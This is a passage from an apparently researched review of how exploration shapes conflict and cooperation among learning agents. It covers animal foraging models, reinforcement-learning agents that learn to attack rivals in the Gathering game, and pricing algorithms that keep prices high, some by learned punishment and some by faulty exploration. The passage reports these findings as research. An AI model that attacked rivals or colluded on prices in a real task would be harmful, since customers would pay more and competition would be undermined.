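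Dubois and Giraldeau object that such models give both animals the same decision. In their own model, the animal that has the food decides whether to defend it, and the other decides whether to try to take it by force. They predict that fights become more frequent as a group grows, then less frequent as it grows further. They also predict that animals fight more often and more intensely when food is in denser clumps. They say that most experimental results are consistent with the model, but that its predictions about how often animals fight still need direct tests.

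Fighting should also affect how many animals search, because it changes what a finder keeps. Successful defence encourages searching, as a larger finder's share does, but fights that leave the finder worse off discourage it. In the earlier group of ten, the number of searchers would fall from three to about two if each finder lost the equivalent of one item by fighting and saved nothing.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed that learning agents can discover fighting for themselves. In its Gathering game, two agents collect apples, which are worth 1 each and reappear after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and hitting the other agent twice removes it from the game for a while. Hits earn no direct reward, but removing the other agent leaves the attacker alone with the apples.

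Each agent used a small neural network to estimate the values of eight possible actions. The exploration rate ε fell from 1 to 0.1 during training, so at first the agents fired by chance about once every eight steps. After 40 million steps, they attacked more in settings where apples were scarcer or where a hit removed the other agent for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further learning changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

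More patient agents attacked more, since an attack brings a benefit only later. Agents with larger networks also attacked more, and Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt prey and get more reward if both are nearby when one catches it. Cooperation was the harder skill in that game, and agents with larger networks cooperated more.

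This suggests that restricting exploration could keep agents from learning to attack in a game like Gathering, but also from learning to cooperate in one like Wolfpack. The experiment didn't test this, because every agent followed the same exploration schedule. Geng and colleagues did vary exploration in their model of a damaged environment, but their agents had only two actions, so they had no difficult skill to learn.

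There is better evidence that making food more plentiful reduces conflict. When apples reappeared so fast that one agent could not collect them all, even patient agents did not learn to attack. In a group that has to find its food, searching less could therefore make food scarcer and increase conflict.

One-sided forgiveness looks less promising. Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones and found that most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had the apples to itself and did even worse than agents in an aggressive pair. The agents could not signal their intentions, so the experiment does not show whether signals would help.

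### Contests with no common interest

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. A wins 1 from B if the choices match and loses 1 to B if they differ. If A chooses heads more often than tails, B learns to choose tails. A then learns to choose tails too, B switches to heads, and the cycle continues.

We can see how exploration affects this chase by using the equation for smooth Q-learning near the equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time. Let u and v be how far A's and B's probabilities of heads are above 1/2, and let both players explore at temperature T. Then

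du/dt = v − Tu

dv/dt = −u − Tv

The terms v and −u make the players circle the equilibrium, while the terms with the temperature T pull both players back toward choosing each action equally often. Their distance from the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−Tt). It falls by almost half with every lap when T is 0.1, but stays constant when T is zero, so the players then circle forever.

Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021) prove a much more general version of this result in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*. It covers any network in which each agent plays a two-player game with each of its neighbours, using the same strategy against all of them. The agents' payoffs, each multiplied by a suitable fixed weight, must always add up to zero across the network. If every agent keeps exploring at a constant positive temperature, there is exactly one quantal response equilibrium,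 and the agents approach it exponentially fast from any starting point where they play every action with positive probability.

The proof tracks a measure of the distance between the agents' current behaviour and the equilibrium. Because one agent's gain is always another's loss, the effects of the payoffs on this distance cancel out, leaving only the effects of exploration, which always reduce it. In a stag hunt, the effects of the payoffs don't cancel, which is why several equilibria can exist at low temperatures.

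In simulations of a two-player game, one exploring agent was enough to stop the cycling. A network of seven agents needed more exploring agents. When only three explored, some of the others ended up behaving differently from one run to the next, but every run led to the same outcome when all seven explored.

Agents can converge and still be in conflict. Suppose A is a raider who attacks one of two sites and B is a guard who can protect only one. Exploration steadies their behaviour at an equilibrium, but A still attacks in every round and succeeds half the time, as it did on average while they were circling.

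Reducing exploration would only slow the approach to equilibrium, and stopping it altogether would bring back the cycling. Signals wouldn't help either, since a raider that revealed its target would lose. Forgiveness would have no cooperation to restore, because no outcome is better for both sides. To reduce the conflict, somebody would have to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing raids. Sellers competing on price, by contrast, can all be better off when prices are high.

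## How can the way algorithms explore raise prices without any threat?

A pricing algorithm that keeps no record of past prices cannot punish a rival for undercutting it. When two such algorithms compete, the only equilibrium is the one-shot Nash price. If their prices stay above that level, this is usually the spurious collusion described in the first section, in which an algorithm could earn more by lowering its price but has not learned to do so. Whether it learns this depends largely on how the algorithms explore.

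### Spontaneous coupling

Two agents without memory can keep returning to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, even though defecting always earns more. This is the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza describe. We can follow it in the money game from the first section, with g = 1.8. Suppose two ε-greedy Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0 have been cooperating for some time. The starting values are illustrative.

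| Period | A plays | B plays | Payoffs (A, B) | A's estimates afterwards (C, D) | B's estimates afterwards (C, D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 3.50, 3.49 | 3.51, 3.45 |
| 1 | D, at random | C | 3.80, 1.80 | 3.50, 3.51 | 3.42, 3.45 |
| 2 | D | D | 2.00, 2.00 | 3.50, 3.43 | 3.42, 3.38 |
| 3 | C | C | 3.60, 3.60 | 3.51, 3.43 | 3.43, 3.38 |

A's random defection earns it a high payoff, so A now rates defecting slightly above cooperating. The defection also lowers B's payoff enough to make B prefer defecting. In period 2 both defect and earn only 2.00, which lowers each agent's estimate of defecting. Their estimates of cooperating don't change because neither cooperated in that period, and in period 3 both go back to cooperating.

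A's estimate of 3.50 is roughly what cooperating earns when B also cooperates. Cooperating against a defector would earn 1.80, but A can learn this only by cooperating while B defects. A seldom does so, because it explores rarely and the two agents tend to return to cooperation together. Each random defection against a cooperating partner raises A's estimate of defecting by only about 0.02. Several such defections are needed to raise that estimate above the estimate of cooperating again, and then another joint defection lowers it.

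In Banchio and Mantegazza's simulations, with ε at 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents settled on defection only when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated most of the time, with short, irregular spells of joint defection.

### The threshold exploration rate

To find out when this can last, Banchio and Mantegazza replace the random updates with their averages. While both agents favour cooperation, each agent's estimates change according to

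dQ(C)/dt = α(1 − ε/2)[r(C) + δQ(C) − Q(C)]

dQ(D)/dt = α(ε/2)[r(D) + δQ(C) − Q(D)]

where r(C) and r(D) are the average payoffs of the two actions against the other agent's current behaviour. When both favour defection, the factors (1 − ε/2) and ε/2 change places, and δQ(D) replaces δQ(C). Unlike in smooth Q-learning, the two estimates therefore move at different speeds. An agent with ε = 0.1 updates its favourite action 19 times as often as the other one.

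Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for two agents with the same starting estimates, cooperation can last only if

ε < 1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold for ε is 0.18 when g is 1.2, 0.42 when g is 1.5, and 0.67 when g is 1.8. It rises with g because the gain from defecting shrinks, so the agents need more trials to detect it. When g is 1.8, the formula implies that the agents favour cooperation about 99 percent of the time if ε is 0.1 and 90 percent if it is 0.5. This share falls to one half as ε approaches the threshold, and above the threshold the agents always end up defecting. Even below it, some starting estimates lead to permanent defection.

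The proof covers only agents that start out identical. When agents start with different estimates, the equations behave chaotically, but average cooperation in the simulations was close to what the formula predicts.

Coupling can also lead competitors to divide up a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers that could bid on three search keywords, one for each advertiser's brand and one neutral. Bidding on all three was always the best choice for each advertiser. But in 18 of 50 runs, each learned not to bid on the other's brand. This raised their expected profit per round from 0.30 to 0.60, because each faced no competition for its own brand and paid only the reserve price.

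### Updating every estimate at the same speed

Coupling depends on the difference in speed between the two estimates. In the money game with g = 1.8, defecting pays 0.20 more than cooperating whatever the other agent does. Let G be Q(D) − Q(C). If both estimates moved at the same speed α, the terms with δ would cancel and we would have

dG/dt = α(0.20 − G)

G would then approach 0.20 from any starting point, and the agent would learn to defect. When the speeds are unequal, the agent compares estimates formed at different times. During joint defection, its estimate for defecting soon reflects a partner that defects, while its estimate for cooperating still reflects a partner that cooperated.

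Banchio and Mantegazza prove that, for a large class of learning algorithms, an agent that updates all its estimates at the same speed learns to take an action that is always strictly better than its alternatives. This holds even if the other agents use different algorithms.

Synchronous updating is one way to equalise the speeds. After each period, the agent calculates what every action would have earned against the other agent's actual move, and updates all its estimates. In period 2 of the example, A would have lowered both estimates at once, cooperating toward 1.80 and defecting toward 2.00.

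Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, compared the two kinds of updating in a simulated price competition. Two sellers had a unit cost of 2 and could choose among 100 prices up to 10, the most that customers would pay. Sellers that updated only the price they had charged could end up close to the monopoly price, while synchronous updating could bring prices down to the competitive level. Adding some simple economic reasoning to the sellers that updated one price at a time also changed their prices considerably. Banchio and Mantegazza explain the effect of synchronous updating. They prove that sellers in this market will learn to charge one of the two equilibrium prices, 2.03 or 2.13, if they explore a little and update all prices at the same speed.

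A synchronous seller needs more information than an ordinary Q-learner. It has to know its rival's price and how much it would have sold at each price it could have set. Calvano and colleagues point out in their 2023 study that such an algorithm no longer learns entirely by itself, and its behavior depends on the information its designers provide.

Synchronous updating may not help in games with several equilibria either. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao (2024) prove that it always leads to the Nash equilibrium in a class of price games that have only one equilibrium. But they cite a study of auctions with three unequal bidders and several equilibria, in which synchronous updating made the bidders compete less.

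### Optimistic starts and random trials

Sellers that update one price at a time can still learn to compete if they explore in the right way. Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring in the bare Bertrand market from the first section, where sellers choose among 15 prices and the equilibrium price is about 1.07. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting.

One group of sellers used optimistic initialisation, while the other used ε-greedy exploration with neutral starting estimates. Here ε is the exploration rate, which falls from 1 to 0 during a run, whereas Calvano and colleagues use ε for the probability of exploiting. The rate fell below 1 percent after about 11,500 periods, by which time a seller had tried each price at random more than 160 times.

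When the sellers had no memory, those that explored at random almost always ended at a price of 1.07 and never more than one step above it. With a grid of 100 prices, they ended almost exactly at cost. The optimistic sellers settled on prices far above cost. When Calvano and colleagues combined the two methods, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost.

Optimistic sellers can get stuck because they judge a price by what it earned when they tried it, which depended on the rival's price at the time. Suppose a seller tries 1.90 a few times while its rival charges less. It sells nothing, so its estimate of what 1.90 earns drops. Later both sellers arrive at 2 and earn 0.50 each. A price of 1.90 would now earn 0.90, but the seller has no reason to try it again because its estimate is still low.

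Xu and Zhao prove that this can happen at any price in their class of games. Without exploration, two memoryless Q-learners always end up charging the same price, because a seller with the higher price earns nothing, and its estimate for that price falls until it switches to another. Once they share a price, each seller's estimate for that price settles at what it earns there. If both sellers' estimates for all other prices are lower, neither will change price again, however much it could gain by undercutting.

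Calvano and colleagues then let the sellers remember the previous period's prices, which made punishment possible. Sellers that explored at random still priced competitively when their discount factor was low, meaning that they gave little weight to future profits. Their prices rose with the discount factor. At high discount factors, they earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit and punished price cuts. The optimistic sellers charged high prices even with a discount factor close to zero, when a threat of future punishment could not have influenced their pricing.

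This is good evidence that exploration alone can determine whether prices are competitive, because both groups had the same market and learning rule. The comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of how sellers explore from the effect of how much they explore, since optimistic sellers stop exploring once their estimates match the payoffs they receive.

### Experiments that move in step

In *Frontiers*, Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) studied sellers that use the upper confidence bound rule, which favours prices they have rarely tried. Each seller sees its own profit but not its rival's price. Its algorithm treats profit as depending only on its own price, as if the seller were a monopolist.

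In their main simulations production costs nothing, and each seller's sales are

0.48 − 0.9 × own price + 0.6 × rival's price

The Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, a seller's profit would be as follows:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 0.40 | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| Seller charges 0.80 | 0 | 0.192 |

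The lower price is better whatever the rival does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. But the upper confidence bound rule uses randomness only to break ties, so two sellers with the same past results will make the same choice. In the first two periods, each seller tries each price once. Suppose one starts with 0.40 and the other with 0.80, and then they swap. Both have now earned 0.240 at the low price and nothing at the high one, so from period 3 on they always charge the same price.

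After that, a seller charges 0.80 only when its rival does too, and earns 0.192. When it tries 0.40, its rival tries it in the same period, and each earns 0.144. Both sellers therefore come to rate the high price as better. They never observe the 0.240 that either could earn by cutting its price alone.

Hansen and colleagues prove that, with two prices and no noise in demand, the sellers' prices always match from the third period on, and the share of periods at the low price falls toward zero. With the profits above, the sellers would still test the low price in roughly 11,000 of the first 2 million periods, but because they always test it together, the tests never correct the mistake.

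With more than two prices, the same problem makes each seller misjudge demand. If a seller raises its price by 0.10 while its rival's price stays the same, its sales fall by 0.09. If both raise their prices by 0.10, each seller's sales fall by only 0.03. A seller that sees only joint changes will conclude that its sales are 0.48 − 0.3 × price. The best price for that demand curve is 0.80, which is the price a cartel would charge.

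Noise in demand can prevent this because it gives the two sellers different results. Their experiments then stop coinciding, and each can discover that the lower price earns more. Hansen and colleagues simulated sellers with 91 possible prices for 2 million periods and added a random amount to each period's profit. When this amount ranged between −10 and 10, up to about fifty times what each seller would earn at the monopoly price, prices ended close to the Nash price of 0.40. When it ranged between −0.1 and 0.1, they ended close to 0.80. Between these extremes, prices rose as the noise decreased. How much noise is enough to restore competition is an open question, and the proof covers only the case without noise.

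Independent random trials prevented high prices at every noise level. When both sellers used an ε-greedy rule with ε at only 0.01, their prices ended close to the Nash price. Spontaneous coupling occurs at low exploration rates, but these sellers probably avoided it because they rated each price by the average of all its past profits. A rarely tried price has few observations, so each new one changes its average more, and its estimate moves about as fast as the others. Upper confidence bound sellers also use averages, but this does not help them if they never charge different prices from each other.

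### What happens in the very long run

Sellers stuck at a high price might still leave it eventually if they never stop exploring. Suppose two agents explore forever at a small constant rate ε. Random moves will eventually take them away from any outcome, but they will spend most of their time at outcomes that are hard to leave. A state is stochastically stable if the agents still spend a positive share of their time there as ε shrinks toward zero.

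*Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) shows that when agents explore enough and then gradually stop, an exact relationship between the learning rate and the payoffs determines whether they learn to cooperate or defect.

Xu and Zhao extend this approach to memoryless Q-learners that care about future profits and choose among many prices. Their result covers prisoner's dilemmas, Bertrand competition with identical products, and some auctions. With ε-greedy exploration, only the Nash equilibrium is stochastically stable. Sellers at any higher price can begin to move toward it after a single random trial, but leaving it takes two random trials in the same period. If ε is 0.001, single trials happen about once in a thousand periods and simultaneous ones about once in a million.

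Softmax exploration can lead to a different result because agents that use it rarely try actions they rate poorly. Sellers that have come to rate competitive prices very low will almost never test them. Xu and Zhao note that, according to Dolgopolov, mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable under softmax in some prisoner's dilemmas.

According to Xu and Zhao, ε-greedy sellers do reach the competitive price, but usually long after a simulation would have ended. This is how they explain why the theorem seems to contradict the many simulations in which memoryless algorithms keep prices high. Exploration starts the undercutting that brings prices down, but it also makes low prices look better than they are.

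Suppose two sellers in the bare Bertrand market have a discount factor of 0.9 and both charge 2. Each earns 0.50 per period, so its estimate for that price is 0.50/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If a seller then tries 1.07 at random, it earns only 0.07, but Q-learning adds 0.9 × 5 for future profit and moves the estimate for 1.07 toward 4.57. Yet a seller that always charged 1.07 would earn at most 0.07 per period, worth 0.70 in total.

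When the sellers later undercut each other down to a price whose profit they have overestimated, they earn much less than expected, and both go back to higher prices. Each round lowers the inflated estimates a little, but further random trials raise them again. Xu and Zhao compare the process to a random walk that ends only when it reaches the Nash equilibrium.

In their simulations, the time this took grew faster than exponentially with the discount factor. It became manageable when they stopped at least one seller from trying prices that would have lowered its profit. They argue that this also explains an earlier finding that prices become competitive when a firm finishes exploring before a competitor enters its market and only the newcomer explores after that.

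Xu and Zhao also tested Banchio and Mantegazza's theory, which predicts that less exploration should lead to more cooperation in the money game. When they reduced the exploration rate ε from 0.1 to 0.00001, agents cooperated less for g up to 1.6. With the lower ε and a learning rate of 0.005, agents eventually learned to defect even at g = 1.87, where defecting pays only 7 percent more than cooperating. Xu and Zhao explain that the two agents stay identical in the theory, while their estimates diverge in real runs. Once this leads both agents to defect, they rarely return to cooperation.

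These runs lasted at least a billion periods, compared with 100,000 in the original simulations. A seller that changed its price every minute would take about 1,900 years to reach a billion periods. Customers could therefore pay high prices for as long as a pricing algorithm is in use, even if it would eventually learn to compete.

Xu and Zhao's account also gives some reason to doubt Calvano and colleagues' view that memoryless algorithms fail to compete because of optimistic initialisation. Heavy random exploration early in a run can also inflate the estimated values of low prices, even if the starting values are neutral. The competitive prices that Calvano and colleagues found with random exploration may therefore depend on the discount factor and on how exploration fades.

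### High prices against a seller that learns well

In all the cases so far, at least one seller misses a chance to earn more by cutting its price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that prices can be high even if neither seller misses such a chance and neither makes threats.

One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, which guarantees that its average profit over time will be almost as high as the best single price would have earned against the same sequence of rival prices. The learner can see its rival's prices and work out what each of its own prices would have earned, much like an agent with synchronous updating. Stricter algorithms, called no-swap-regret, also guarantee that the seller could not have earned much more by replacing every use of one price with another. Earlier work showed that average prices become competitive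 if both sellers use no-swap-regret algorithms.

Now suppose the other seller draws its price from the same distribution in every period and ignores what the learner does. Production costs nothing, customers buy from the cheaper seller, and they pay at most 1. Let the probability that the other seller's price is above p be 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to just below 1. The learner makes the sale 74 percent of the time if it charges 0.50 and 46 percent of the time if it charges 0.80, and it earns 0.37 on average either way. It gains nothing by cutting its price, and a tiny change to the distribution would make a price just below 1 its best choice.

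The learner therefore settles on a price just below 1. The fixed seller undercuts it 63 percent of the time and also earns about 0.37 per period. Customers pay 0.74 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices end up at a substantial fraction of the monopoly price whenever a no-regret learner faces a seller that earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. The fractions they can prove are small, but their numerical results suggest that 0.74 is possible. If the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, the other seller can also draw its prices from a fixed distribution chosen so that neither seller would gain by switching to any other algorithm. The seller using the fixed distribution has a reason not to undercut more often, because the learner would respond by lowering its own price. The learner would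 do this because it adapts to its rival's prices, not because anyone programmed it to punish undercutting.

So even a seller that evaluates every price correctly cannot guarantee competition if its rival learns differently. Synchronous updating led to competition in Asker and colleagues' market when both sellers used it.

Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the result but objects to calling it collusion, because collusion requires choices by at least two parties. The learner does what any good pricing algorithm should do when demand is stable, so only the fixed seller is behaving uncompetitively. Hartline concludes that regulators would have to act against sellers that use such fixed prices, whether they are manipulating the market or just pricing naively, because it may be hard to tell the two apart.

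## Do pricing algorithms punish undercutting, or do they stop testing it?

An algorithm that remembers the last period's prices can respond when a rival undercuts it. If two such algorithms keep their prices high, the collusion may be genuine, or it may be spurious because they stopped trying price cuts too soon. Most of the evidence comes from one simulated market, where researchers have seen similar behaviour but drawn opposite conclusions.

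### The simulated market

For their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues built a market in which two sellers, each with a unit cost of 1, offer different products. In each period, both choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, a range that extends slightly beyond the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Each seller's algorithm sets its price based on both sellers' last prices, so it has to learn what to charge in each of 15 × 15 = 225 states.

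If both sellers charge the monopoly price, each earns about 0.34 per period, compared with 0.22 at the Nash price. A seller that cut its price to 1.66 while its rival stayed at 1.93 would earn 0.41.

The sellers are ε-greedy Q-learners whose exploration rate fades from 1 toward 0. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, ending each session once neither seller's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and how fast exploration faded, the average profit-based collusion index was between 0.7 and 0.9. It was 0.85 in the setting they examined most closely, where the discount factor was 0.95. Both sellers ended at constant prices in 64 percent of those sessions, and prices cycled in the rest. The index fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

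### Forcing a price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues used an impulse-response test. After a session had settled, they forced one seller to undercut for a single period, at the price that would earn it the most in that period if its rival's price stayed the same. They then let both sellers follow their learned strategies again.

After one seller was forced to cut its price, the rival cut its own in the next period, and both prices then climbed back to their earlier level, usually within five to seven periods. If both sellers had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped its price to about 1.55, whether the forced cut was large or small. The price war made the cut unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. On average, the seller that undercut lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit.

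In the market that Tran and Yu (2026) study in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, even a seller that cares only about current profit should partly follow a rival's price cut, so lowering its price in response is not in itself a punishment. They calculate that such a seller would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the rival's cut. They ran two copies of the market, one with a forced price cut and one without, and found that Q-learners lowered their prices by 130 percent of the cut, much more than short-run profit can explain.

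### The case for genuine collusion

When Calvano and colleagues forced one seller to cut its price only slightly, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers charged about 1.55 in the next period. The researchers argue that this is what one would expect of a punishment, since a system that was just drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first.

They also compared each seller's strategy with the best reply to its rival's. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best reply at the prices they reached. On average, sellers gave up only 0.2 percent of their profit by not playing a best reply.

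The effect of patience is another argument that the algorithms punish undercutting. Undercutting from the monopoly price gains a seller about 0.07 once. If the rival then charged the Nash price forever, the seller would lose about 0.11 in every later period. This threat deters undercutting only if the discount factor is above about 0.39. In the simulations, the collusion index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16 as the discount factor fell to 0.35. Sellers without memory, which cannot punish, also ended close to the competitive level.

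The evidence on patience is weaker than it looks, because the discount factor affects how Q-learning works as well as how much a threat is worth. Xu and Zhao's memoryless sellers took far longer to reach the competitive price when they gave more weight to future profits, even though they had no way to punish each other. Calvano and colleagues also found that the index rose slightly when they lowered the discount factor still further, which they attribute to a change in the effective speed of learning.

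Exploration also seems to have influenced what kind of punishment the sellers learned. Calvano and colleagues never observed grim trigger. They explain that with so much experimentation, a random price cut would soon have trapped both sellers in a permanent price war, so only strategies that restart cooperation could survive.

Timo Klein obtained similar results in 2021 with sellers that take turns setting prices, so that each price stays in place for two periods. When Klein allowed more possible prices, the sellers more often ended up in price cycles, though prices were still above the competitive level. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also finds that Q-learners punish price cuts. Its market is simple enough to reveal their strategies, and the most successful algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift.

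### The same response to a price rise

*On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) found that these algorithms also start a price war after a rival raises its price. Some pairs settled on an outcome worse for both than the Nash equilibrium, and punished departures from it. A human cartel would have little reason to punish a member for charging more, since the other members gain its customers.

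Epivent and Lambin accept that, in an equilibrium, a seller can respond to any unexpected price, even an increase, with a price war. This can deter undercutting as effectively as responding only to price cuts. Win-stay, lose-shift is similar in that it responds the same way whichever player defected.

The seller that made the cut may also contribute to the price war. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021), algorithms can learn reward and punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions. In such a scheme, a seller that has cut its price keeps charging low prices for a while under its own strategy, so the cut reduces its profit even if the rival never reacts. The paper calls this self-punishment. In the test by Calvano and colleagues, the seller that had undercut also charged a low price in the following period, before its rival had reacted. They take this as a sign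 that it anticipated the punishment, but self-punishment would also produce that low price.

### The same pattern without an equilibrium

In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) reduced the market to two prices, the low Nash price and the high monopoly price, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 0.368 and the other earns 0.118.

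They then constructed a pair of strategies that passes the impulse-response test without being an equilibrium:

| Prices last period | Seller A charges | Seller B charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
| A low, B high | Low | Low |
| A high, B low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

If a researcher forces A to undercut, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one. The cut leaves A worse off if its discount factor is above 0.27. But A never responds when B undercuts, so B could earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338 by always charging the low price. Forcing B to undercut would have shown that A doesn't punish it. With 15 prices, however, there are many more possible deviations, and one forced cut tests only one of them.

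Den Boer and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations of the two-price market. In 41 percent of them, both sellers ended up using win-stay, lose-shift, in 2 percent both used grim trigger, and in 4 percent both always charged the low price. The remaining 53 percent did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so collusive equilibria cannot explain all the high prices.

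How often sellers learned a collusive equilibrium depended on how fast exploration faded. Win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium only if exploration is rare enough, as in Barfuss and Meylahn's model. With these payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, the exploration rate ε must be below 0.29. The table shows results from separate runs of 1,000 simulations each.

| Periods until ε falls to 0.29 | Pairs ending in win-stay, lose-shift or grim trigger |
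|---|---|
| 123 | 1% |
| 1,231 | 16% |
| 12,309 | 46% |
| 123,086 | 54% |
| 1,230,860 | 55% |

Slower fading gave more pairs time to learn genuine collusion, but the share levelled off at just over half.

### Does collusion come too late to matter?

Den Boer and colleagues argue that a firm would gain almost nothing from this kind of collusion. The algorithms need at least 400,000 periods to settle, but at a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after the first 165 periods add less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted total. During those 165 periods, the algorithms price almost entirely at random. They still earn more than the Nash profit, but only because most of the 15 possible prices are above the Nash price. If the prices were spread evenly around it, random pricing would earn 22 percent less than the Nash profit.

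The figure of 165 periods depends heavily on the discount factor. A seller that changes its price once a day and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7 percent has a discount factor of about 0.9999. Its horizon is about 84,500 periods, which is still well short of 400,000.

A patient seller would also do better with a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard bandit algorithm that picks prices at random but favours those that have earned more. They scored each seller's discounted profits from the first period on, using a scale like the collusion index. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each scored 0.49. When one of them switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and its rival's fell to 0.26.

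Calvano and colleagues pointed out that prices start to rise well before learning is complete, and that firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them. Den Boer and colleagues reply that a simulation cannot teach an algorithm what real customers are willing to pay. The published version of *Artificial Collusion* adds that the results require both sellers to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings, which suggests the sellers would need an explicit agreement. These are good reasons to doubt that firms would choose such algorithms independently, but they don't explain why prices are high once two of the algorithms have finished learning.

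### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) addressed that question in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market for 2 million periods each, then turned off both learning and exploration. The average collusion index, computed from prices, was 0.67. The average price of about 1.78 would score about 0.87 on an index computed from profits, so their sellers behaved much like the original ones.

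The forced price cut also had much the same effect as before. The rival lowered its price in nearly every pair, and the cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. On average, the seller forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 in the price war.

In this test, a seller undercuts once and then goes back to its old strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices each seller could charge if its rival's strategy stayed fixed. Switching to that sequence raised a seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already earning as much as they could.

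A single price cut can fail even when a longer plan would succeed, because a seller's strategy is a table of 225 prices, most of which it has rarely used. A rival might punish the first cut but, after some other combination of prices, keep its price high while being undercut. Seller A does this in den Boer and colleagues' example. A seller that knew the rival's whole table could steer toward that combination and stay there.

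Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a clever opponent could hardly exploit their trained algorithms. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only single price changes, made at the prices sellers actually reached. If they are right, this would explain why the first study found a loss of 0.2 percent and the audit found 17.5 percent.

Other parts of the audit are less decisive. In 960 pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price rise, which confirms Epivent and Lambin's finding. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same outcome from all 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the recovery after a price cut is no evidence of punishment, because these pairs would recover from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found the same in 92 percent of their sessions and saw it as a sign that sellers restart cooperation. Two players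 using win-stay, lose-shift also return to cooperation from every state and can be in equilibrium, so the recovery is compatible with both views.

The audit also matched each seller with a program that starts at a high price and plays grim trigger. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers undercut it. They had not faced such an opponent in training, so this is only weak evidence about how they would price against their own partners.

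### Matching sellers with new partners

A seller that has learned a general rule against undercutting should also be able to collude with a new partner. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-matching sellers from different sessions, with exploration turned off but learning still on. The collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the time the original learning had taken.

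Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, turned learning off as well, and prices fell to about the Nash level on average. They describe the strategies as overfitted, meaning each works only with the partner it was trained with. In the larger test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134 when agents were given new partners. It was no higher when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

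This is good evidence that the sellers had not learned a general rule, but it does not show that threats were absent within the original pairs. A punishment that ends after a few periods works only if the two sellers' strategies bring them both back to high prices at the right time, and there is no reason to expect that when the strategies come from different sessions.

Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that collusion persisted after re-matching when they limited the information that strategies could use. In the version that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe, each seller could see only its own last price, so it could not react to a rival's price cut. Retaliation therefore cannot have kept these prices high.

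### Why profitable cuts go untried

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their results to the way exploration fades. At first the sellers try every price in every state, but their rivals are choosing mostly at random, so these trials reveal little about how a trained rival will react. As ε falls, the sellers visit fewer and fewer combinations of prices, and their estimates for the other combinations depend on a few old visits or on the starting values. The sellers have stopped testing their rivals' strategies by the time those strategies are stable enough to exploit.

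To check this account, they increased the number of possible prices without increasing the amount of training. The collusion index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100, as they had predicted. But with 100 prices each seller's table has a million entries, so 2 million periods update each entry only twice on average. An index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculated is also the best price against a rival that chooses at random. The sellers with 100 prices may have learned little more than how to price against a random rival.

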